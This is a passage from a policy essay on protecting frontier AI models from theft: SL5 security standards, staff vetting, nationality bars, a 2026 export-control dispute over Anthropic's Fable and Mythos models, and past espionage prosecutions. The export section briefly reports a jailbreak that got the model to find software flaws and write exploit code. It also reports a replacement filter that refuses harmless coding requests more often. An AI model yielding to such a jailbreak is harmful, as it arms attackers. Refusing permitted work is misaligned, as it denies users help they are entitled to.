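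That still leaves training and research, where people change the software constantly and large amounts of data have to move. A year before RAND's report, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, asked in a talk whether a laboratory could keep running its models at all under SL5 (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*). RAND's design would let a laboratory run a finished model for a few users who are willing to wait, but it doesn't help a laboratory that wants to build the next model at full speed.

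### What companies cannot do alone

A company with enough money doesn't need anyone's permission to isolate a network, cap its outbound data, shield rooms and require two approvals. But it can't easily find out which foreign service is targeting it or how, and it can't know what listening devices that service currently hides in walls and equipment, because counterintelligence agencies learn this from cases they keep secret. Government contractors can also buy encryption devices of a higher grade than the standard requires, and the government has not shared some American anti-tampering technology for hardware because it is too sensitive.

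Testing is the clearest case. A company can hire people to attack its systems, but not people with a state's stock of secret software flaws. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems using such flaws, physical break-ins, deception and stolen employee credentials. Without such tests, a laboratory could meet every requirement in the standard and still not know whether it would withstand the kind of attacker the standard is meant to stop.

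Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 study, includes these exercises in a proposed national programme that the White House would coordinate. The government would share threat intelligence, fund research on tamper-resistant hardware and build small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He thinks companies will underinvest in security if left alone, because they bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft and fall behind rivals that spend less on security. When he wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

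*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) goes further and argues that Washington must treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility, not a private business decision. So far the government has mostly been studying the problem. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, put the SL5 standard and a RAND standard for SL3 on a workshop agenda (NIST, 2026) and published a draft analysis of security gaps in AI data centres.

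### The price in speed

Most of the burden falls on research. Engineers who are used to running code as soon as they change it would have to get it tested and signed before it could access the weights. Thiergart warned in 2025 that the strict division of information usual in secret government programmes would cause a prohibitive loss of productivity at AI companies. She also doubted that many engineers would move to a remote desert site to be near the machines. The standard allows secure offices in cities, which addresses the second concern, but the task force isn't sure that anyone can protect a long-distance link against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

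Training one model across several sites may become impractical, because the machines have to exchange very large updates and enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect over a network. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could swap updates once a day on encrypted drives. The ban on network connections would seriously hinder a laboratory that needs more power than one location can supply.

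Chip makers have to design security features in before they finalise a chip, so a laboratory that asks for them afterwards must wait for a later generation. Secure buildings also take years to plan and construct. Nevo therefore proposes building the capability now and leaving open whether to use it, which avoids most of the slowdown until a model justifies it. The buildings and chips would still cost money, and some of it would be wasted if nobody ever used SL5.

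### Whether locks on machines spare people

Compared with wiretaps or loyalty files, these controls take away very little of the public's liberty. Capping a cable's bandwidth or shielding a rack doesn't require informers or searches of strangers' homes. Staff have to leave their phones outside, work in pairs and let the company log what they do, which is a real imposition but a common one in places that guard valuable things. The public does lose access to any model kept in an SL5 enclave, and whoever controls the enclave has exclusive use of it.

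Supporters of technical controls can therefore argue that good locks make harsher measures on people unnecessary. For the weights, much of this is right. Thiergart and colleagues say they rely on dual authorisation partly because private background checks are weak against sophisticated spies. If each person with access had a one percent chance of working for a foreign service, both members of a randomly chosen pair would be compromised about once in 10,000 cases. A real service would try to recruit two people who work together, so the true odds are worse, but it would still need to succeed twice. The low cap also means that even a successful intruder would need months. Watching students, journalists or people outside the industry adds little to these protections.

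The same standard still calls for a detailed personal disclosure from every employee it covers, and only people with its highest level of vetting may enter the protected rooms unescorted. Its designers evidently didn't think the machines could replace checks on the people who run them. They may be right about the few who handle the hardware. The case for checking everyone else so thoroughly is weaker, because most of them never get near the weights.

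The claim does not hold for algorithmic insights. A page of notes passes through a one-megabit link in about a fortieth of a second, and an engineer can carry the idea home without using the link. RAND has a separate set of security levels for insights, with 44 ways of stealing them, which reflects how little an enclave for weights protects know-how. A government that wants to protect insights will still be drawn towards measures aimed at people, however well the laboratories guard their files.

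Timing may matter as much as design. A government can order background checks or widen surveillance within weeks, while chips and buildings take years. If a serious theft happened in 2027, officials would have the intrusive measures available but not the technical ones. Even the task force's target of six months to switch on SL5 is about as long as a leading model keeps its lead. A laboratory that waited until the model existed would therefore finish protecting it around the time rivals caught up.

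## Vetting and monitoring laboratory staff

A government could order background checks on AI researchers within weeks, but finishing them would take most of a year. The usual method is the security clearance, in which the government investigates a person and decides whether they may see classified information. An agency or approved contractor has to sponsor the applicant for a job that requires a clearance. Most frontier AI work isn't classified, so most laboratory staff could not get a clearance today even if their employer wanted them to have one.

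### How a clearance works

An applicant for a security clearance fills in a questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about past homes and jobs, contacts abroad, debts, drug use, arrests and some kinds of psychological treatment. Lying on it is a crime. Investigators then check credit, police and other records, and for the higher clearances they interview people who know the applicant. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) performs about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). Some intelligence agencies add a lie-detector test and a psychological examination. The whole procedure takes nine to twelve months on average, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*.

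An official called an adjudicator then judges the file against 13 guidelines that the director of national intelligence has published. Their subjects include allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, money, alcohol, criminal conduct, sexual behaviour and the handling of protected information. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that ease it, so debts that followed a job loss count for less than debts from gambling. The adjudicator considers the applicant as a whole but must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which in practice means against the applicant.

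Someone refused a clearance receives a written statement of reasons. A contractor's employee can respond to it, ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and appeal to a board inside the Defense Department. Refusal rates have varied widely. The Federation of American Scientists reported that in fiscal 2014 the NSA refused 9.2 percent of applicants and the FBI 0.1 percent. The agencies may have counted differently, but at a laboratory with 3,000 staff, the NSA's rate would exclude 276 people and the FBI's would exclude three.

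The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders about every five years. It now runs continuous automated checks of their records, and an alert can prompt a new inquiry at any time. ClearanceJobs (2021), a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported that in fiscal 2019 about 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information and 2.9 million had active access. More recently, DCSA counted 984,000 contractor staff in continuous vetting, about a quarter of everyone enrolled, which implies a total of roughly 3.9 million.

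Published waiting times for clearances vary with what is measured. ClearanceJobs reported that in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret one, and that adjudication took longer than investigation in both cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 and 40 days for the same quarter because it covers only the investigation and only the fastest 90 percent of cases. GAO found that 86 percent of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a DCSA official says the agency is trying to have AI make very small decisions and then bring them to a human. DCSA's backlog grew from 98,000 cases in January to more than 152,000, partly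 because continuous vetting produced so many alerts to resolve.

If vetting takes 243 days, rivals could catch up with a new model before a researcher hired to work on it is cleared to start. Agencies avoid this delay by letting roughly 80 percent of new workers start on a preliminary decision, based on clean forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks. A laboratory could do the same, but it would give access to people it had barely examined.

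### The private substitute

The SL5 standard includes a version of this system that a company can run by itself. Thiergart and colleagues sort every job into five tiers (separate from the SL1 to SL5 scale) according to how much harm its holder could do. Tier 1 covers ordinary corporate access, and tier 5 covers the custodians of the weights.

Everyone, even in tier 1, completes a "Private SF-86", which the company checks against whatever sources it can lawfully use. In tiers 4 and 5, it also interviews the employee and their referees. The company repeats the screening every 18 months in tier 1 and every 13 months in tier 5. Monitoring increases from periodic criminal checks to close observation of everything a custodian does on the protected systems. Tier 3 staff must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Tier 4 staff give notice when they travel, and custodians accept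 restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

The two-person rules guard against failures in this vetting. Two authorised people must be in the protected rooms at all times, and a tier 4 employee who has passed every interview still needs a tier 5 escort. At least one custodian must help approve any sensitive operation on the weights.

The first open question Thiergart and colleagues list is whether a company can ever vet its staff well enough to resist a leading state, or whether it would need the government's help and perhaps new laws. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later version of the control, offers two options and rates a formal government partnership as the stronger one.

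There are good reasons to doubt that private vetting is enough. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial checks typically cover criminal records and past employment. These checks can't show that someone is open to blackmail or in touch with a foreign intelligence service, and companies can't consult secret government files. Companies can still catch cruder attempts. North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities, and careful identity checks would expose many of them. The agenda's more than 20 experts rated enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not put them among the ten most important priorities.

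Private vetting would also create records that spies could steal. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, described how Chinese state hackers took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including people's answers on their clearance forms. A laboratory that collected a Private SF-86 from every employee would hold records of its staff's debts, relationships and foreign ties. The intruders who got into Anthropic's business systems in October 2026 reached pay details. If a company can't keep a capable state out of its files, collecting these forms could make its staff easier for that state to recruit.

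### California's right to see the report

Most leading American laboratories are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background checks by outside firms. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that an employer must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry will cover, obtain written permission, and provide a copy of the report on request.

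This requirement protects people from false reports when they apply for ordinary jobs, but in a counterintelligence check, a spy might learn from it what the investigators had noticed and perhaps how they found it. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the requirement can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

Just Security discusses two ways around this obstacle. The government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies with security, including "assisting with personnel vetting". Alternatively, Congress could override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave them in force for everyone else.

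The first option has a serious flaw: a researcher whose employer received a one-line adverse recommendation might get neither a statement of reasons nor a chance to answer it, though a person refused a clearance normally gets both. Ayres noted that even the AEC allowed people to rebut derogatory information. Congress could require the government to give the researcher an unclassified summary and a hearing. This would protect investigators' sources almost as well as silence would, and it would let an innocent person correct a mistake.

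### How many innocent people fail

Even with access to every government file, investigators would be looking for very few people. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Academies, 2003) examines how this affects lie detector screening, using a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a fairly accurate test that examiners could set to be suspicious or lenient.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people per spy caught | Spies who pass |
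|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 200 | 2 |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 20 | 8 |

The suspicious setting fails only 16 percent of innocent people, but there are 999 of them for every spy, so nearly everyone who fails is innocent. To catch eight of the ten spies while failing only one innocent person for each spy caught, the test would have to be wrong about only one innocent person in 1,250. The lenient setting passes nearly everyone, including most of the spies.

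Supporters of screening answer that a failed test should lead to an investigation, not a dismissal. This would reduce the harm a good deal, but investigators would have to look into 1,606 people to find eight spies, and the two spies who passed would have gained an official sign of trust. The same arithmetic applies to background checks, whose error rates are harder to estimate than a polygraph's because nobody knows how many spies have passed a background check.

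Some spies have certainly got past security screening. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while selling secrets to Moscow. Ana Montes, already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, passed one in 1994 and kept spying until 2001. Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years, never had to take one. These cases include only spies who were caught, so they don't show how often screening works or how many people it deters from applying. But Ames and Hanssen both began spying years after they were hired, so even a perfect investigation at the start would not have found any spying.

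The Ames case supports monitoring staff after they start work. Ames was conspicuously rich for a civil servant, and CIA investigators eventually matched his bank deposits to the dates of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. They could do that because they had first narrowed the search to people who knew about the agents he betrayed. A similar search would be much harder at a laboratory where hundreds of employees had access to the model weights.

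### Ayres's prediction about workers

Ayres expected that the authorities might dismiss plutonium workers for belonging to dissident groups, or give a respectable reason for a dismissal that was really meant to silence someone. He also thought workers could lose their jobs over their sexual conduct or personal finances.

Workers at the Kerr-McGee nuclear fuel plant in Cimarron, Oklahoma, had to take lie-detector tests before they could work, and the company demoted anyone who refused and gave them menial jobs. Examiners asked whether they had talked to newspaper reporters, belonged to the union, taken part in "anti-nuclear activities" or had an affair with a colleague. Karen Silkwood, a union activist who was gathering evidence of safety failures, worked at the plant until she died in a car crash in November 1974 on her way to meet a reporter. Having an affair or belonging to a union seems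 unlikely to predict plutonium theft, so the questions make much more sense as a way to find out who was talking to outsiders.

In the 1970s, the courts still offered some protection. They could make the government ask for authority openly, and sometimes win better procedures, but they did not stop it from getting the authority. In *Schneider v. Smith* (1968), the Supreme Court considered a merchant seaman whom the Coast Guard had questioned about his political associations before it would let him work on American ships. The Court ruled that Congress had given the president power to protect ships from sabotage, but not to examine seamen's beliefs. The AEC concluded that it couldn't run background checks on plutonium workers without express permission, so it went to Congress, which passed the 1974 law on "character, associations, and loyalty." In 1959, the Court had objected to the government's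 revoking a contractor's clearance on the word of witnesses he could not question. President Eisenhower issued a new order the next year that included a right to a hearing.

Ayres expected judges to go further and defer to officials once the danger seemed great enough, and the Supreme Court did so in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base that serviced submarines carrying nuclear missiles. The Navy refused him a security clearance over past convictions and a drinking problem, then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. The Court held, five to three, that the board that hears federal employees' complaints could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures but not whether the refusal was right. The majority thought that clearance decisions were predictions that outsiders are badly placed to second-guess, and that officials should err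 on the side of refusal.

*Egan* leaves some room for review. In another case that year, the Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims, and judges have since disagreed about how far that ruling extends to clearances. But a person who suspects that the stated reason is a pretext must persuade a court to examine whether it is the real one, and *Egan* makes courts reluctant to do so. This is the second of the two dangers Ayres described.

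He was wrong to expect that legislators could not take a reasoned approach. Also in 1988, Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which forbids most private employers from using lie detectors on their staff, as Kerr-McGee did. The Act does not cover government employers, and it lets certain security agencies test their contractors' staff. Moving a laboratory from private vetting to government clearances could therefore bring back polygraph tests.

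### What happens to staff who criticise their employer

The guidelines don't list disagreement with an employer as a security concern, and most clearance holders who complain about their managers presumably keep their clearances. Pressure on critics is more likely to come from the parts of the system that rely on judgement. The federal guidance that the SL5 standard builds on advises insider threat teams to use personnel records, because "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" often precede insider crimes. That may well be true, but an engineer who repeatedly objects that a model is unsafe will also look disgruntled and have conflicts with colleagues. The monitoring will therefore pick out critics unless someone distinguishes them from potential criminals.

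An employer can also end a person's access without accusing them of anything. A clearance depends on having a job that needs it, so a manager can cut off a critic's access by moving them to other work. Because this isn't a refusal, the critic can't appeal. Federal law forbids revoking a clearance in retaliation for certain protected reports, but simply arguing with a boss doesn't count as one.

Governments have used clearances against critics too. In 1954 the AEC withdrew the clearance of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer after a hearing on charges that included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The panel found him loyal but voted two to one against him, and the government did not annul the decision until 2022. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former official who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election, and suspended those of his colleagues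 at the security company SentinelOne. Krebs resigned from the company within days. If all of an AI company's staff needed clearances, the company would have a strong reason to keep them from angering the president.

Leaving the vetting to the company avoids this but removes other protections. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, so the constitutional rights that Ayres hoped judges would defend would not apply to a tier 5 decision by a company's security chief. Staff would still be protected by employment law, including the California statute that laboratories find inconvenient.

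### Vetting only the few who can move the weights

Most of these harms grow with the number of people a company vets. Suppose 50 of a laboratory's 3,000 employees can move the weights. At the suspicious setting in the National Academies' example, about 480 innocent people would fail if everyone took the test, and about eight would fail if only those 50 did. If a foreign service concentrated on the 50 and recruited one of them, about ten innocent people would fail for each spy caught, instead of 200.

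Just Security proposes vetting foreign staff according to their access. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people. Those who work with unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would face questions about contacts and business ties in certain countries, and the few who could move weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something close to a clearance investigation. Some officials would rather exclude foreign staff altogether, but a company could apply the same levels of vetting to all its staff. The government already bases the depth of vetting for its own workforce on how much damage a person in each job could cause, according to its *PV Basics Fact Sheet*.

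Strict vetting would still intrude heavily on those 50 people, and anyone refused would need to be given reasons and a hearing outside the company. But they could know the terms before taking the job, and a company can usually find other work for someone who declines the vetting. It could not do that if every post required the same disclosure, as under the SL5 standard with its Private SF-86. A written list of the actions that trigger strict vetting, such as holding a share of the keys to the weights, would also make it harder for managers to impose it on a colleague they find troublesome.

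Graded vetting protects algorithmic insights less well, because hundreds of researchers may know how a model was trained. A company that strictly vetted all of them would again be screening a large workforce to find a few spies.

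## Barring foreign nationals from models

Sorting researchers by nationality takes far less work than examining hundreds of them individually. American export law already restricts access to some technology by nationality, and in June 2026 the government applied it to two of Anthropic's models for 18 days.

### How firms live with deemed exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with military uses. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under these rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign. So an engineer in Texas who shows a controlled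 chip-making process to an Indian colleague on a work visa has exported it to India, but would not have if the colleague had a green card.

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have worked under this rule for decades. They use technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. BIS expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. A good plan lets most employees work normally and isolates the few who need a licence. According to Just Security, each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might be diverted. The firm must keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide. Nationals of partner countries can see some technology without a licence.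 Chinese nationals have no comparable exception, and under the separate rules for weapons technology the government's policy is to refuse them licences.

An AI laboratory would need to adapt such a plan, because its models can produce controlled information on request. Someone testing an unreleased model's knowledge of chemical weapons might receive technical details that appear in none of the company's restricted files. Just Security therefore recommends that laboratories log what staff ask a model and how it responds.

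The number of people a control affects depends on what the government treats as the export. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the weights would affect only laboratory staff, since the weights of a commercial model never leave the company's servers. A control on particular dangerous answers would affect some customers, and a control on any use of the running model would affect every foreign customer. In June, Commerce chose the last and broadest option.

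### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring all foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees, from using either model without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

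This was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Such letters take effect at once, with no public notice or comment. BIS had sent them to Nvidia about chip exports to China, but the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

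Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Andrew Reddie of Berkeley said in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that the full shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Officials told Anthropic orally that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that recalling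 models over such findings would halt new releases across the industry. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models had found the same flaws and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that result. It also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and thought them extraordinarily strong.

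On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

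By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also refused harmless coding requests more often. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick, in his withdrawal letter, also relied on the company's promises to report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on releasing current and future models. He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises. The export control order had concerned one jailbreak, but the promises extended to future models, even though an executive order ten days before the letter had made government review of new models voluntary.

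### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, which makes it a strange basis for barring a Canadian or a Briton. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these powers against all foreign persons worldwide.

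More fundamentally, letting someone use a model over the internet may not be an export at all. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software was not an export if the user received neither the technology nor the source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted BIS could already regulate it.

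The government could answer that customers can distil a model from its replies, so access slowly transfers the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay offers a close parallel against this argument. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the machine-readable version, yet the regulations exclude that version from deemed exports. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. He thought a ban on all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters could stop those answers.

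No court settled the question. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

### What the government left unexplained

The government didn't publish the June 12 letter, but Bloomberg did four days later. Kessler told the House committee that the decision was based on a risk evaluation and named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. In August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) were still asking what standard the administration had used, which officials decided such cases, and how a company could offer evidence or appeal.

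Officials had a good reason to keep details of the jailbreak secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to the standard or the appeal procedure. Unless those are public, outsiders can't easily tell whether Commerce was responding to a danger or acting on a grudge against a company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court over military use of its models. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. That is consistent with a grudge, but also with officials really believing that Fable's safeguards were weaker.

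The order was also poorly suited to the danger officials described. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and a foreign hacker can use an American's stolen account. To exclude foreign customers, a company has to check every customer's nationality. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to allow it to collect citizenship data.

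The dispute was mostly about customers misusing a model, so it is weak evidence about controls against theft. The order did bar foreign staff from the two models, but it was too brief to show whether such a bar stops spies or drives researchers away. The order is much better evidence of how much discretion one official has. Lutnick withdrew a product from a worldwide market with a confidential letter, without the usual review by other departments, and ended the order before a judge could rule on it.

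### Barring foreign staff from every laboratory

Just Security, citing The Information, reports that administration officials had earlier considered going further and barring foreign employees at American laboratories from frontier models altogether. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order.

Barring foreign nationals would affect a large part of the field. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, a figure that Just Security dates to July 2023. The largest group came from China. According to another count, in WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, 38 percent of the top AI researchers working in the United States were originally from China and 37 percent were American.

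Neither figure gives the share that a bar would exclude, because many of these people have since become citizens or permanent residents. The laboratories don't publish their own numbers. If half of the 70 percent are now citizens or permanent residents, the bar would still exclude about a third of the leading researchers.

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up a sample of authors from a leading AI conference in 2019. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that of 100 top Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that half of those presenting at the same conference in 2025, wherever they now work, began their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019.

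Supporters of nationality controls can point out that intelligence services put pressure on their own nationals, often through family at home. Lohn told Congress's commission that China coerces some AI researchers. A company can check a passport in minutes but has little hope of detecting a secret meeting with a foreign official. Kraus argues for more high-skilled immigration in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (2025), but grants that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal secrets for their government.

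Nationality is a poor guide to who is under pressure from a foreign government. A bar on foreign persons would let in a new American citizen whose parents live in Beijing and keep out a Norwegian with no ties to China. Ames, Hanssen and Montes, who spied for years despite American security screening, were all Americans. A foreign intelligence service that knew the rule would also try to recruit people with green cards.

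Suppose that 300 of a laboratory's 3,000 staff are nationals of one country, and that country's intelligence service has recruited two of them and one of the other 2,700. This assumption favors nationality controls, since it makes the 300 people 18 times as likely to be spies as the other staff. Barring them all would remove two spies and 298 innocent people, or 149 innocent people for each spy, and would miss the third spy. If the laboratory instead gave the 300 the lie-detector test from the National Academies' example, at its suspicious setting, about 48 innocent people would fail, roughly 30 for each spy caught. Each of the two spies would have a one in five chance of passing. Nationality is therefore a better reason to look closely at someone than to exclude them.

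A person's contacts and conduct are an even better reason to deny access. Under one provision of the weapons export rules, nationality alone doesn't prohibit access. The provision allows certain transfers if the employer screens staff for regular travel to particular countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. This screening still burdens immigrants, who may travel to see their parents, and a careful spy will lie about contacts. But an innocent person can explain a trip or sell a shareholding more easily than change nationality.

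A bar could also spread the know-how it was meant to protect. An engineer in San Francisco who loses access to the models still knows how the last one was trained, and laboratories in China would gladly hire that engineer. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted, in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), that the June order would convince many Chinese-born researchers to return to China. The Carnegie figures show that few had left by 2025, so a blanket bar would put at risk the advantage the United States still has in keeping them.

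### Since June

No similar order has become public since, but that is weak evidence that BIS has sent none, because the letters are confidential and a company may prefer to comply quietly. The government can also get much of the same result without an order. On 26 June OpenAI limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and called this a short-term step. Kessler told the House committee that laboratories now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary review, which makes the review less clearly voluntary.

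Commerce can also act quickly in public. In November BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that restricts foreign data centres supplying computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on publication, but BIS published its reasons and gave the public 60 days to comment. The rule also formally rescinded the Biden administration's never-enforced AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put model weights on the export control list.

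## Investigating and prosecuting suspected spies

Laboratories use vetting and nationality rules to prevent theft. After a leak, the FBI has to find out who was responsible, and prosecutors have to prove it in court. Prosecution gets more outside review than any other measure proposed for AI, because judges and juries see the evidence. Since the 1990s, American prosecutors have proved some thefts of technology, but they have also charged scientists who had given no secrets to anyone. These scientists had often lost jobs, savings or months of freedom before the review cleared them.

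### Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 the CIA obtained a Chinese document describing the W-88, an advanced American nuclear warhead. The Department of Energy, which oversees the weapons laboratories, assumed the information had come from Los Alamos. Its investigators looked for people there who knew about the warhead and had travelled to China in the 1980s. By 1996 they had settled on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen who worked on the computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions.

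The FBI had some reason to investigate Lee. In 1982 it had overheard him telephoning a scientist it suspected of spying. He also later admitted that he had not reported that Chinese weapons scientists came to his Beijing hotel room in 1988 and asked about the W-88. The mistake was to assume that the leak came from Los Alamos. Robert Vrooman, the laboratory's former head of counterintelligence, said that a description of the warhead had gone to 548 addresses across the government and the military. He also thought Lee's ethnicity was a major reason for the focus on him, which officials denied. An internal Justice Department review led by the prosecutor Randy Bellows later severely criticised the Energy Department's inquiry and faulted the FBI for relying on it.

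In March 1999 the New York Times reported the suspected theft, and the Energy Department fired Lee two days later. Investigators then searched his computer files and discovered that he had copied the equivalent of about 400,000 pages of weapons codes and data to an unsecured network and on to portable tapes, several of which the FBI never found. In December a grand jury indicted him on 59 counts, 39 of them carrying a possible life sentence, but did not accuse him of giving anything to China.

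A senior weapons scientist testified that the files could change the global strategic balance, and the judge refused bail. Lee spent about nine months in solitary confinement and was shackled during his daily hour of exercise. In August 2000 a leading FBI agent admitted that he had wrongly testified that Lee had lied to a colleague, and a veteran warhead designer testified that nearly all the information was already public. The next month prosecutors dropped 58 counts, and Lee pleaded guilty to unlawfully retaining national defence information in return for a sentence of time served. The judge apologised to him and said the officials responsible had "embarrassed our entire nation". Lee also sued over leaks about him to the press, and in 2006 the government and five news organisations settled for about $1.6 million.

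The judge in Lee's case at first deferred to officials, as Ayres had predicted judges would. He changed his mind about eight months later, when the defence produced an expert who knew the material as well as the government's witnesses did.

### Sherry Chen and Xi Xiaoxing

Sherry Chen was a flood forecaster for the National Weather Service in Ohio. On a trip to China in 2012, she met a former classmate who had become a vice minister of water resources, and he asked how the United States paid for repairs to its reservoirs. She looked for an answer, partly in a government database of dams that she entered with a password a colleague had given her. She sent him links to public web pages and referred him to an American official for anything more, and that official reported her.

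In October 2014 federal agents arrested Chen at work. Prosecutors accused her of taking restricted data and of lying about when she had last seen the classmate. They dropped the case in March 2015, a week before trial, but the Commerce Department fired her anyway. A judge at the board that hears federal employees' complaints ordered her reinstatement in 2018, and in 2022 the department agreed to pay her about $1.8 million. By then the department had closed the security unit that investigated her. Senate Republican staff had reported that the unit exceeded its authority for years and singled out employees of Chinese descent.

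In May 2015, armed agents arrested Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia, while he was at home with his family. Prosecutors said he had emailed colleagues in China the design of a "pocket heater", a device for making superconducting films, after promising a company to keep it secret. The emails described a different device, which Xi had helped to develop. Physicists, including one of the pocket heater's inventors, explained this in sworn statements, and prosecutors dropped the charges in September. Any of those physicists could have told the FBI this before the arrest.

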